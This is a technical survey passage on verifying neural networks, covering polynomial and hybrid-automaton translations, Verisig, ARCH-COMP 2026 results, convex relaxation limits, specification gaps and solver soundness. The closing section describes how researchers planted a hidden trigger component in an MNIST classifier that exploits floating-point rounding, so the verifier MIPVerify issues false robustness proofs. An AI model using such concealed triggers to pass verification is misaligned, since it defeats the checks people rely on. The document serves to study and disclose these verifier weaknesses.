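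In general, the right-angle condition gives a system of polynomial equations. The method solves it by homotopy continuation, which starts from a similar system with known solutions and tracks every solution while gradually changing that system into the target. It then discards the solutions with imaginary parts and keeps the closest remaining one.

The number of solutions to track measures how hard the problem is. Take a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and the activation zᵏ, and let s be the smaller of n and m. For typical weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the number is

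k·(1 + (k − 1) + (k − 1)² + … + (k − 1)^(s − 1)).

For squares, the number of solutions is just 2s, but for cubes it is 3(2^s − 1), which roughly doubles with each additional input and neuron. Depth also increases the number. With eight inputs and wide layers, one hidden layer of squares gives 16 solutions and two give 13,120. The network's structure can reduce the number. A simplified attention layer without the usual softmax had at most 1,155 solutions for ten input numbers, compared with 3,069 for a general cubic.

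The experiments covered 160 problems on networks with eight inputs and 6 or 10 hidden neurons. For half of the problems, the researchers had planted counterexamples through training, and the method found a violation in each. Of the other 80, it proved robustness in 46 and refuted it in 34. It took less than 0.06 seconds per problem on networks with squares and 4 to 6 seconds on those with cubes. These networks are tiny, and a general verifier might handle them too, but this method returns the exact radius instead of a yes-or-no answer for one distance.

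### Replacing the whole network with one polynomial

The translations above have constraints for every neuron. The tool ReachNN, released in 2019, ignores the neurons and approximates the whole network with a single Bernstein polynomial, plus a bound on the error. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of a function's values on a grid, with weights that vary smoothly with the input. For the small network and degree 2 in each input, the grid consists of the nine points with coordinates −1, 0 or 1, and the polynomial is

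B = (1 − x1²)(1 + x2²)/4 + (1 + x1)²/2.

None of the nine values exceeds 2, so neither does their average. The largest difference between B and y is 0.75, at the input (0, 0), which gives y ≤ 2.75. With degree 5, which uses 36 grid points, the largest difference falls to 0.49 and the property holds. Convergence is slow at the corner of a ReLU, where halving the error requires about four times the degree.

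In a real network, the largest difference between the network and the polynomial is unknown. ReachNN estimates it by comparing the two at many sample points, then adds a margin for how much they could change between samples, based on a bound on the network's steepness. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and adding neurons hardly affects the size of the polynomial. The main limit is the number of inputs, because a polynomial of degree k in each of n inputs needs (k + 1)^n grid values. Five inputs at degree 5 need 7,776 values, which is manageable for a small controller, but a 784-pixel MNIST image would need 2^784 even at degree 1. The polynomial can go into a Taylor model, a tool for following physical motion that the next section explains.

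### The complexity of exact answers

Exact verification probably becomes harder when activations are not piecewise linear. A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. It can therefore compute any polynomial, and verifying it exactly is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Conversely, any network with semialgebraic activations translates into such a system.

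Complexity theorists call the class of problems no harder than this one the existential theory of the reals. It contains all of NP, and algorithms can solve every problem in it with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. Most researchers expect it to be strictly larger than NP.

The proof that ReLU verification is in NP used a list of the active neurons as short evidence. Squaring has no such list, and the violating input may be impossible to write down briefly. The only positive input with x² = 2 is irrational, and n layers of squaring turn 2 into 2^(2^n), a number with more than 2^n binary digits. For sigmoid and tanh, which contain exponentials, no one knows whether any algorithm can always give the exact answer.

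## How does a network become a hybrid automaton?

When a network steers a car or drone in a closed loop, what matters is where the vehicle ends up, which depends on physics as well as on the network. Mountain Car, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, is a simple example. An underpowered car starts in a valley and must back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. With position p, velocity v and the network's command u, which lies between −1 and 1, each time step computes

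- new p = p + v
- new v = v + 0.0015·u − 0.0025·cos(3p)

Linear constraints cannot express the cosine exactly. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) noted in *Verisig* that a second ReLU network could approximate the physics, but that it was unclear how a proof about the approximation would relate to the real vehicle. They instead translated the controller into a hybrid automaton, a type of model engineers already used for physical systems.

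### Modes, guards and resets

A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes and some continuous variables. In each mode, the variables follow that mode's differential equations. A guard is a condition that allows a jump to another mode, and a reset gives some variables new values during the jump. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in a mode.

A thermostat, for example, has the modes "on" and "off", each with its own equation for the temperature. The guard for leaving "on" might be that the temperature has reached 21 degrees. A bouncing ball needs a reset, because its velocity changes sign when it hits the floor. A tool verifies such a system by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the automaton can reach from the starting set, and checking whether that set touches an unsafe region.

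### Turning a sigmoid into motion

The tool Verisig relies on a property of the sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)): its slope is s(1 − s). Fix a neuron's input z and let g(t) = s(t·z), where t is an artificial time. Then

g′ = z·g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = s(z).

A variable that starts at 0.5 and follows this equation for one unit of time therefore ends at exactly the neuron's output. For tanh, the variable starts at 0 and follows g′ = z(1 − g²).

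Each neuron needs two variables, one for z and one for g. Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons evolve together. When the clock reaches 1, a reset computes the next layer's inputs from the weights and biases, returns every g to 0.5 and sets the clock back to 0. The layers can share variables, so a network with L layers of up to N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus a clock and the output.

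Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, y1 in [2, 3] and y2 in [1, 2], and two sigmoid neurons:

```
Mode 0 (takes no time)
  jump:  z1 := 0.3*y1 + 0.2*y2 + 0.1,   z2 := 0.1*y1 + 0.5*y2 + 0.2
         g1 := 0.5,   g2 := 0.5,   t := 0
Mode 1
  flow:  g1' = z1*g1*(1 - g1),   g2' = z2*g2*(1 - g2),   t' = 1
  jump when t = 1:   u := 3*g1 + 5*g2
Mode 2 (end)
```

All the weights are positive, so u is smallest when both inputs are smallest. At those inputs, z1 and z2 are both 0.9, and u = 8·s(0.9) ≈ 5.69. At the largest inputs, z1 is 1.4 and z2 is 1.5, so u is about 6.49. The output range is therefore about [5.69, 6.49], and the automaton's reachable set for u is the same interval.

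The method does not suit ReLU networks, such as the small network in the earlier sections. A ReLU has a corner at 0, so an automaton would have to branch on the sign of each unstable neuron's input, which reintroduces the case splitting used in the other translations.

*Demo* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) explains that the user closes the loop by adding two jumps for each physical mode. One leads to the network's first mode when a new command is due, and the other returns from the network's last mode with the value of u. Physical time does not advance between the two jumps, so the model assumes the network computes its answer instantly.

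### Taylor models

The translation is exact, but the solver's answer is approximate because no algorithm can compute the reachable set of every nonlinear hybrid automaton. Practical tools instead compute a larger set that contains the reachable set. Verisig passes its automaton to Flow*, an existing tool that uses Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the input set.

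Flow* finds the polynomial by repeated integration. For the sigmoid equation, the first guess is the constant g = 0.5. Substituting it into z·g(1 − g) and integrating over time gives 0.5 + zt/4. Doing the same with this new guess gives

g ≈ 0.5 + zt/4 − z³t³/48.

At t = 1 and z = 0.9, the polynomial equals 0.7098, while the true value is 0.7109. At z = 1.5, it equals 0.8047, while the true value is 0.8176. The error interval has to cover such differences, and Flow* keeps them small by dividing time into short steps.

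A Taylor model keeps z in the polynomial as a symbol, and z depends on the vehicle's starting state, so the model preserves how the command depends on that state. Plain intervals lose this connection. However, the Taylor model's error intervals can grow as the loop repeats. If the enclosure grows wide enough to touch the unsafe region, the tool cannot prove safety, even if no real trajectory enters that region.

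### Can an algorithm always find the answer?

A type of question is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the correct "yes" or "no". Alfred Tarski gave such an algorithm for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparisons. A sigmoid also needs the exponential function. Tarski asked whether statements that include it are still decidable, and the problem remains open.

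The difficulty is testing whether two expressions are exactly equal. If they differ, computing more digits will eventually reveal the difference, but if they are equal, the computation never ends. Schanuel's conjecture says, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the known rules of exponentials. An algorithm could then use those rules to predict which equalities hold. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that statements with exponentials are decidable if the conjecture is true. Ivanov and colleagues showed in 2018 that verification questions about sigmoid networks are statements of this kind, so they are also decidable if the conjecture is true.

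*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves a stronger link: verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one further activation is decidable exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer. The problem is still open. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result, but it also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) describes only a weak version of that conjecture as proved.

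For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues avoid the conjecture by removing the exponentials. In the two-neuron network, let v1 = e^(−y1/10) and v2 = e^(−y2/10). The neurons then become fractions of polynomials:

- s(z1) = 1/(1 + c1·v1³·v2²), with c1 = e^(−0.1)
- s(z2) = 1/(1 + c2·v1·v2⁵), with c2 = e^(−0.2)

Tarski's algorithm can handle these if c1, c2 and the limits of v1 and v2 are rational numbers. Here they are not, since e^(−0.1) is irrational, so the theorem doesn't cover this network as it stands. Changing the biases and input limits by a tiny amount would satisfy the condition. The substitution fails for deeper networks because the second layer puts the output of the first inside another exponential.

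A weaker guarantee, delta-decidability, holds for sigmoid networks of any depth. The algorithm either proves that there is no violation or reports that one exists when every constraint is loosened by a small amount δ. A proof is therefore valid, but a reported violation may be spurious. For example, the two-neuron network satisfies u ≤ 6.5 with a margin of less than 0.01, so a large δ could produce a false alarm, while a small enough δ would give a proof.

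The tool dReach offers this guarantee, but in Ivanov and colleagues' trials it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. Flow* handled a few hundred, so they used it even though it doesn't guarantee an answer.

### The Verisig experiments

The Mountain Car controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoids and a tanh output. A run earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1·u² at each step. Developers usually consider the task solved if the average score over 100 random runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that every run that starts between −0.6 and −0.4 scores at least 90.

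They split this range into 13 intervals by hand and proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours of total computing time. Verisig found no proof for the remaining interval, from −0.6 to −0.59. The researchers then found that a run from −0.6 scores only 88, a fault that a test based on averages could easily have missed. They suggest retraining the network with more runs from that end of the range.

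Flow* bounds its errors with interval arithmetic, so large weights produce large errors. To prepare for the proofs, Ivanov and colleagues therefore kept the norm of the sigmoid layers' weights below 1 during training. Flow* also accepted a cosine only in differential equations, not in a step-by-step update, so they gave the cosine its own mode and computed it by integration, much as they did for the sigmoid.

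In the second experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons steered a simulated quadrotor along a planned path. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan for 30 control steps, which keeps it clear of the obstacles. The proof covered all 16 parts of the starting set and took 11 to 59 minutes for each. The network chooses among eight fixed commands, and whenever the enclosure allows more than one choice, Flow* must follow each one separately, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

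Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with a MILP on networks alone, with no physical system attached. The networks had two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. To match Verisig's precision, the MILP needed about 100 linear pieces for each sigmoid, each with its own binary variable. The MILP was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers. As the number of layers grew, its running time rose exponentially, while Verisig's rose linearly.

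This is weaker evidence against MILP than it seems. The encoding took its bounds from interval arithmetic alone, although Tjeng and colleagues had shown that tighter bounds can help a lot. The comparison also left out CROWN's linear bounds for sigmoids, which appeared in the same year.

### Dropping the differential equation

At t = 1, the polynomial that Flow* finds by integration becomes 0.5 + z/4 − z³/48. These are the first terms of the sigmoid's own Taylor series, so a tool can write them down directly. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, rebuilt Verisig on this basis. For each layer, the new version

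1. applies the weights and biases to the Taylor models from the previous layer,
2. uses interval arithmetic to find the range of each neuron's input,
3. replaces the activation with a polynomial around the middle of that range, plus an error interval, and
4. substitutes the model from step 1 into this polynomial.

For example, if a neuron's input z lies between 0.094 and 0.277, the sigmoid equals

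0.546 + 0.248·(z − 0.185) − 0.0115·(z − 0.185)²

up to rounding of the coefficients and an error of less than 0.00002. Ivanov and colleagues note that a higher degree makes the error smaller, but this works only when the input range is narrow enough. Around 0, for instance, the sigmoid's Taylor series converges only for inputs between −π and π.

The new version proved the same properties about ten times faster in most tests. Most Mountain Car intervals took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. In a cruise-control test, each part of the starting set took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The gain was smaller for the quadrotor, where the physics took up more of the running time.

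The hardest test was a model racing car that had to turn a corner without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. Its network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took 21 laser distance measurements as input. The formula for each measurement depends on which wall the beam hits, so the automaton has to branch whenever a beam could hit more than one wall. The new version needed less than an hour for each of 40 starting intervals, while the old one needed more than a day for some of them.

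On the cruise-control problem, Ivanov and colleagues also compared the new version of Verisig with the star-set tool NNV, after tuning both to similar running times. Verisig's reachable sets were much smaller. A likely reason is that Verisig treats the network and the physics as one system, while NNV analyses them in turn and can lose precision each time it passes results from one to the other.

Later tools extended the use of polynomials. Verisig 2.0 (2021) added preconditioning, which keeps the error intervals small, and *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents another tool for the same kind of problem.

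### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for physical systems with neural network controllers. In the latest round, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Verisig took part in earlier rounds but not in this one.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach and immrax use linear bounds from CROWN. None of these four tools integrates the sigmoid equation, but Verisig's other main idea, following the network and the physics together, is still in use. CROWN-Reach keeps the link between state and command by running Flow* on the physics and combining the resulting Taylor models symbolically with the linear bounds on the network. The hybrid automaton remains a natural model for physical systems that switch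 between modes.

The table gives the time that three of the tools took to prove some of the properties:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, controller trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
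| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 227 s, smaller starting set | Undecided | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The cruise-control property took Verisig 25 minutes for each of 20 parts in 2020. The 2026 tools proved it in seconds, for a slightly larger starting set. The networks and the hardware differ, so the methods may account for only part of the improvement.

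The fourth tool, immrax, took only 0.12 seconds on cruise control, but it solved a different problem. It models the network as updating its command continuously, while in the benchmark the network updates it every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result, as in a single-pendulum benchmark where the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found that it fails under continuous updates.

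Katz and colleagues checked whether single advisories were sensible, but closed-loop verification can check whether an aircraft that follows the advisories for ten seconds avoids a near collision. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested this for VerticalCAS, a relative of the ACAS Xu system, at four initial rates of descent. When the simulated pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, both tools proved safety for the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder, only the slowest descent was safe. The original specification covers every permitted sequence of accelerations, so these proofs are narrower than it requires.

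No tool proved the CartPole or docking property for the full starting set. In CartPole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 runs of the network. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty with docking to its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove that the rule holds after halving the range of initial speeds.

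The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and returning tools solved nearly the same problems as the year before, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must also bound the behaviour of the physical system, and errors carry over from each control step to the next.

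## What does each translation preserve, and what does it lose?

Each of the five translations keeps some parts of the problem exactly and approximates or leaves out others. The table compares them, ignoring rounding. Its last row gives upper bounds on the output of the small network, whose true maximum is 2.

| | Mixed-integer program | SMT formula | Abstract domain | Polynomial constraints | Hybrid automaton |
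|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for | ReLU, max pooling | ReLU; sigmoid if the solver accepts exponentials | ReLU, but only with star sets or hybrid zonotopes | ReLU, polynomials | Sigmoid, tanh |
| Is a reported violation real? | Yes | Yes, if the formula is exact | Not always | Not always, once relaxed | Not always |
| Physics | Piecewise linear | Mostly linear | With a reachability tool | Polynomial equations | Differential equations and jumps |
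| Growth | One binary variable per unstable ReLU | One true/false choice per unstable ReLU | A few bounds per neuron | Matrix side grows with the number of variables, or its square at order 2 | One mode per layer, two variables per neuron of the widest layer |
| Main cost | Search, and bounds for each neuron | Search | Splitting when bounds are loose | Size of the semidefinite program | Following motion in small time steps |
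| Bound on y | 3 relaxed, 2 solved | 2 | 4 with intervals, 3 with linear bounds | 2.41 | Unsuited to ReLUs |

*SART* (Xu et al.) points out that mixed-integer solvers, SMT solvers and branch-and-bound tools all need a two-way choice for every unstable ReLU. They differ mainly in how quickly they rule cases out.

A failed proof is also more useful with some translations than with others. A mixed-integer or SMT solver that finds a violation returns an input that the user can run through the network. A semidefinite solver returns only a matrix of averages, and a reachability tool returns only a set that overlaps the unsafe region.

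### One linear program behind many methods

Several translations become the same problem once a tool relaxes them. The relaxed mixed-integer program and Planet's SMT formula both use the triangle around each ReLU's graph, while CROWN and DeepZ use looser shapes that contain the triangle. All four methods give y ≤ 3 for the small network, and none can prove a tighter bound without splitting.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to every method that replaces an activation with a convex constraint on one neuron's input z and output h, over a known range of z. The tightest such constraint is the convex hull of the activation's graph, the smallest convex shape that contains it. For a ReLU, this is the triangle. Any other valid constraint of this kind contains the triangle, so it admits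 at least as many false values. The best bound these methods can give therefore comes from one linear program over all the triangles, with smaller programs of the same kind supplying each l and u.

Another group of verifiers is subject to the same limit, even though they keep the true ReLU. They drop the equations that connect the layers and instead add each equation's violation, times a multiplier, to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that this bound is no better than the linear program's. For given multipliers, the verifier can optimise each neuron separately, and each neuron contributes a linear function of z and h. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, so replacing the ReLU with its triangle doesn't change the bound.

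Existing tools might have been far from the limit, in which case better algorithms could have closed most of the gap. To test this, Salman and his co-authors solved the full linear program for a range of networks on a cluster of 1,000 processors, which took more than 22 processor-years. They compared the results with those of a fast approximation that Wong and Kolter published in 2018, a standard attack, and MIPVerify with a one-hour limit. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Each figure is a bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after some permitted change.

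| Training, and largest change per pixel | At least (attack) | At most (mixed-integer) | At most (full linear program) | At most (fast approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the fast approximation's own bounds, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

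In the third row, the full linear program improves on the fast approximation by about 10 percentage points. But the mixed-integer solver proved that the true share is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 points of the linear program's 61.6% come from the relaxation. The gap is much smaller in the last row, where training had adapted the network to this kind of bound. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may matter little for such networks.

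In tests on ten images from each dataset, the smallest change with which the attack fooled MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the linear program could prove harmless. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. The smallest change that can fool the network lies between these two values, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks.

### Ways past the barrier

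The barrier applies only to constraints that involve a single neuron's z and h. A tool can avoid it by using constraints that include the inputs that make up z. The inequalities of Anderson and colleagues do this and lower the small network's bound from 3 to 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verifiers that use this kind of relaxation. The faster one needs no general linear-programming solver, yet it verified more than the best possible method subject to the barrier.

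Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. In the small network, |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2. A ReLU's output is at most the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2. No constraint on h1 alone or h2 alone can express this. Finding such constraints takes a lot of computation, since a group of k neurons can have 2^k patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduce the computation by linking only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules that branch-and-bound tools use to decide which neuron to split, because those rules are already designed to find neurons with loose bounds. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on MNIST networks and took 17% less time.

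Semidefinite relaxations link neurons through the products of their values, which lets them reach 2.41 on the small network. Branch-and-bound verifiers instead remove a neuron's error by splitting on it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) concludes that how much such a verifier can handle depends on how well it chooses the next neuron to split.

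### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

Many networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. If every function had a network that a simple relaxation could bound exactly, we could try to train those networks and verify them without splitting.

Intervals fail this test on the absolute value. The obvious network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], intervals give an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 proof by Mirman and co-authors that no ReLU network for |x| avoids the problem. However, an earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function and any error above 0, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that training would find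 it.

Baader and colleagues asked the same question about tighter relaxations. They count a relaxation as exact for a network only if it gives the true range of outputs on every box of inputs. The table shows whether a suitable network exists for every function of each type:

| Function | Intervals | Triangles | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, always rising or always falling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
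| One input, convex | No | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any continuous piecewise-linear function | No | Unknown in 2023 | Yes |
| Larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2) | No | No | Yes |

The last line is surprising because the range of max(x1, x2) on a box is trivial to compute from its values at the lower and upper corners. A network can compute this function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5, so the output can appear to reach 1.5. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation that also includes x2 can bound the ReLU above by 1 − x2, which gives the exact maximum, 1.

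But no convex relaxation is exact for every network, even with unlimited computing time. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs in [−1, 1] and the following network:

```
u1 = ReLU(-x1 - 1.5*x2 - 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(-x1 + 1.5*x2 - 0.5)
output = |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|
```

The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the third, where the output is 0, although the true minimum is 1. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot remove (1, 1) later, however precisely it treats each layer. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

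Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing several layers together still fails on some networks if the relaxation covers only a fixed share of the layers at a time, even 99%. This is because adding enough layers that pass their values on unchanged can always keep the network's two critical parts out of the same group. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh activations, and the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

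Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a chosen input set. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so the designer must already know that range. The same clipping can make plain interval bounds exact. If f is the network above for max(x1, x2), then 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f)) computes the same function on the unit square, and plain intervals give its exact range, [0, 1]. The "No" in the table still holds because the new network's bounds are exact on the whole square but not on every smaller box.

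A complete verifier based on convex relaxations therefore has to split the problem into cases. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each case takes much more computation, though, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Changes made before the solver starts

All these results take the network and the property as given, but in practice people often change one or both to suit the tools. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition reproduces the benchmark designers' accounts of such changes.

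Some changes only move part of the property into the network. In one benchmark, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the property limits how far these settings may violate the grid's physical constraints. VNN-LIB cannot express the sines and cosines in those constraints, so the designers added layers that compute the violations. Another benchmark compares an aircraft controller's output with a linear function of its input. To work around a limitation of VNN-LIB, the benchmark's designers added a layer for the comparison and a connection that carries the input to the end of the network.

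A proof about the enlarged network carries over to the original if the extra layers are correct. But Roy and colleagues object that when users merge models this way, the file they verify is no longer the one they deploy. VNN-LIB 2.0 reduces the need for merging and lets queries refer to hidden layers, but its arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines would have to stay in the network.

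Other changes replace the system itself:

- **Database index.** The original system is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction selects the network that runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so the designers trained one larger network to do the whole job.
- **Aircraft taxiing.** The controller steers by camera images. The benchmark puts an image generator in front of it, which reduces the input to the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings.
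- **Quadrotor stability.** A small ReLU network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, takes the place of the equations.
- **Object detection.** A much smaller network replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector, and the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels.

A proof about the single database network does not apply to the original tree. The taxiing proof covers the images that the generator can produce, which may not include what a real camera would capture in fog. The quadrotor proof may not hold for the real vehicle, which is why Ivanov and colleagues avoided such approximations. These substitutions are reasonable in a contest between tools, but the results do not certify the original systems.

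### Properties and what users mean by them

Even a correct proof about the right network can miss what the user cares about. The developer of a self-driving car wants it to recognise pedestrians, but local robustness covers only small changes to each pixel. These include noise that no camera would produce, but not a one-pixel shift of the whole picture, which can turn black pixels white along every edge. Local robustness also doesn't require the labels to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "road" is perfectly robust.

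*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) relates this problem to the lack of a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. Proving robustness in all of these regions gives no guarantee for an image of a pedestrian that falls outside them.

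Definitions of robustness also differ. Cordeiro and colleagues define it as a limit on how far the output scores can move, while a typical competition property concerns whether the label changes. Moving scores of 0.51 and 0.49 by 0.02 each can swap their order and change the label, while moving scores of 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.3 each leaves it the same. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such mismatches between the property used in training and the one later verified.

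Properties of controllers are usually closer to what users mean because the inputs are physical quantities. "The intruder is straight ahead and approaching" becomes ranges for the five ACAS Xu inputs. Even so, 35 of the violations that Katz and colleagues found were acceptable behaviour, so the formal property was stricter than the intended requirement.

A network's inputs often differ from the quantities the user thinks in, since the surrounding program may rescale or combine measurements first. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language to address it. The user writes a car's safety condition in metres and supplies the function that converts metres into network inputs, and a compiler produces the queries for the verifier.

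*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) gives an example in which the user's quantities are a0 and a1, but the network receives x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. A VNN-LIB query can include x0 and x1 but not a0 or a1, so the compiler must solve the equations and replace a0 with 0.5(x0 + x1) and a1 with 0.5(x0 − x1). This is easy with two variables, but simple elimination methods become impractical at the size of ordinary verification problems.

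This approach also needs a formula that connects the user's terms to the network's inputs, and no such formula exists for the meaning of a sentence. safeNLP, one of the 2025 benchmarks, checks small classifiers that recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each question, converted them in the same way and drew the smallest box around the results. The property to verify is that the classifier recognises every point in the box. Some points may correspond to sentences with a different meaning or to no sentence at all, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof covers the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, but not the language model that produces its input.

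## Where does soundness break?

Even with the right network, the right property and a sound translation, a verifier can return "verified" for a property that is false. The solver may make rounding errors, the verifier's code may contain a bug, or the proof may assume exact real arithmetic while the network in use rounds every result. Most tools supply no evidence with a "verified" answer, so such mistakes are hard to notice.

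### Solvers that accept near misses

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. Because of this rounding, a solver that required every constraint to hold exactly would reject correct solutions, so solvers allow small violations. Many verifiers use Gurobi, and the *Tolerances and User-Scaling* section of its manual gives the default limits. An inequality may be violated by up to 10^−6, and a variable counts as a whole number if it lies within 10^−5 of one.

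In the mixed-integer encoding of the small network, the constraint h1 ≤ 2·a1 switches the first ReLU off when a1 is 0. The solver also accepts a1 = 0.00001 as 0, so h1 could be 0.00002 when it should be 0. That error is too small to affect the property y ≤ 2.5. But if the encoding used a million in place of 2, h1 could reach 10, and the solver could report a violation that does not exist. Tight bounds therefore make the solver more reliable as well as faster.

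The tolerances are absolute, so large weights can magnify their effect. An error of 10^−6 in one neuron's output becomes an error of 1 after multiplication by a weight of a million. Gurobi warns that replacing a large coefficient with a chain of smaller ones does not help, because the error grows just as much along the chain.

The errors described so far only add false solutions, but a solver can also lose true ones. This is more dangerous because a verifier treats "no solution" as a proof. Gurobi demonstrates the problem with a linear program that has 2,172 variables. Changing the variables' units leaves the program mathematically the same, and the solver found the same optimum after a script rescaled them by random factors of up to 1,000. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost immediately and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". In a verification query where every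 variable has bounds, that answer would mean "verified". Gurobi attributes the failure to fixed tolerances and extreme scales rather than to a bug, and recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited this kind of weakness in MIPVerify. They built small networks with weights so large that rounding can wipe out the term that decides the class, depending on the order in which a computer adds the terms. The network added them in an order that preserved this term, and its class changed within the permitted inputs, but the solvers missed the change. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and every run ended in a false proof.

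They then hid a similar component in the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had calculated that 4.38% of test images were open to attack. The altered classifier worked normally unless the image contained a particular small change, which made it output the next label instead. This change was within the permitted limit for every image, so the correct figure was 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

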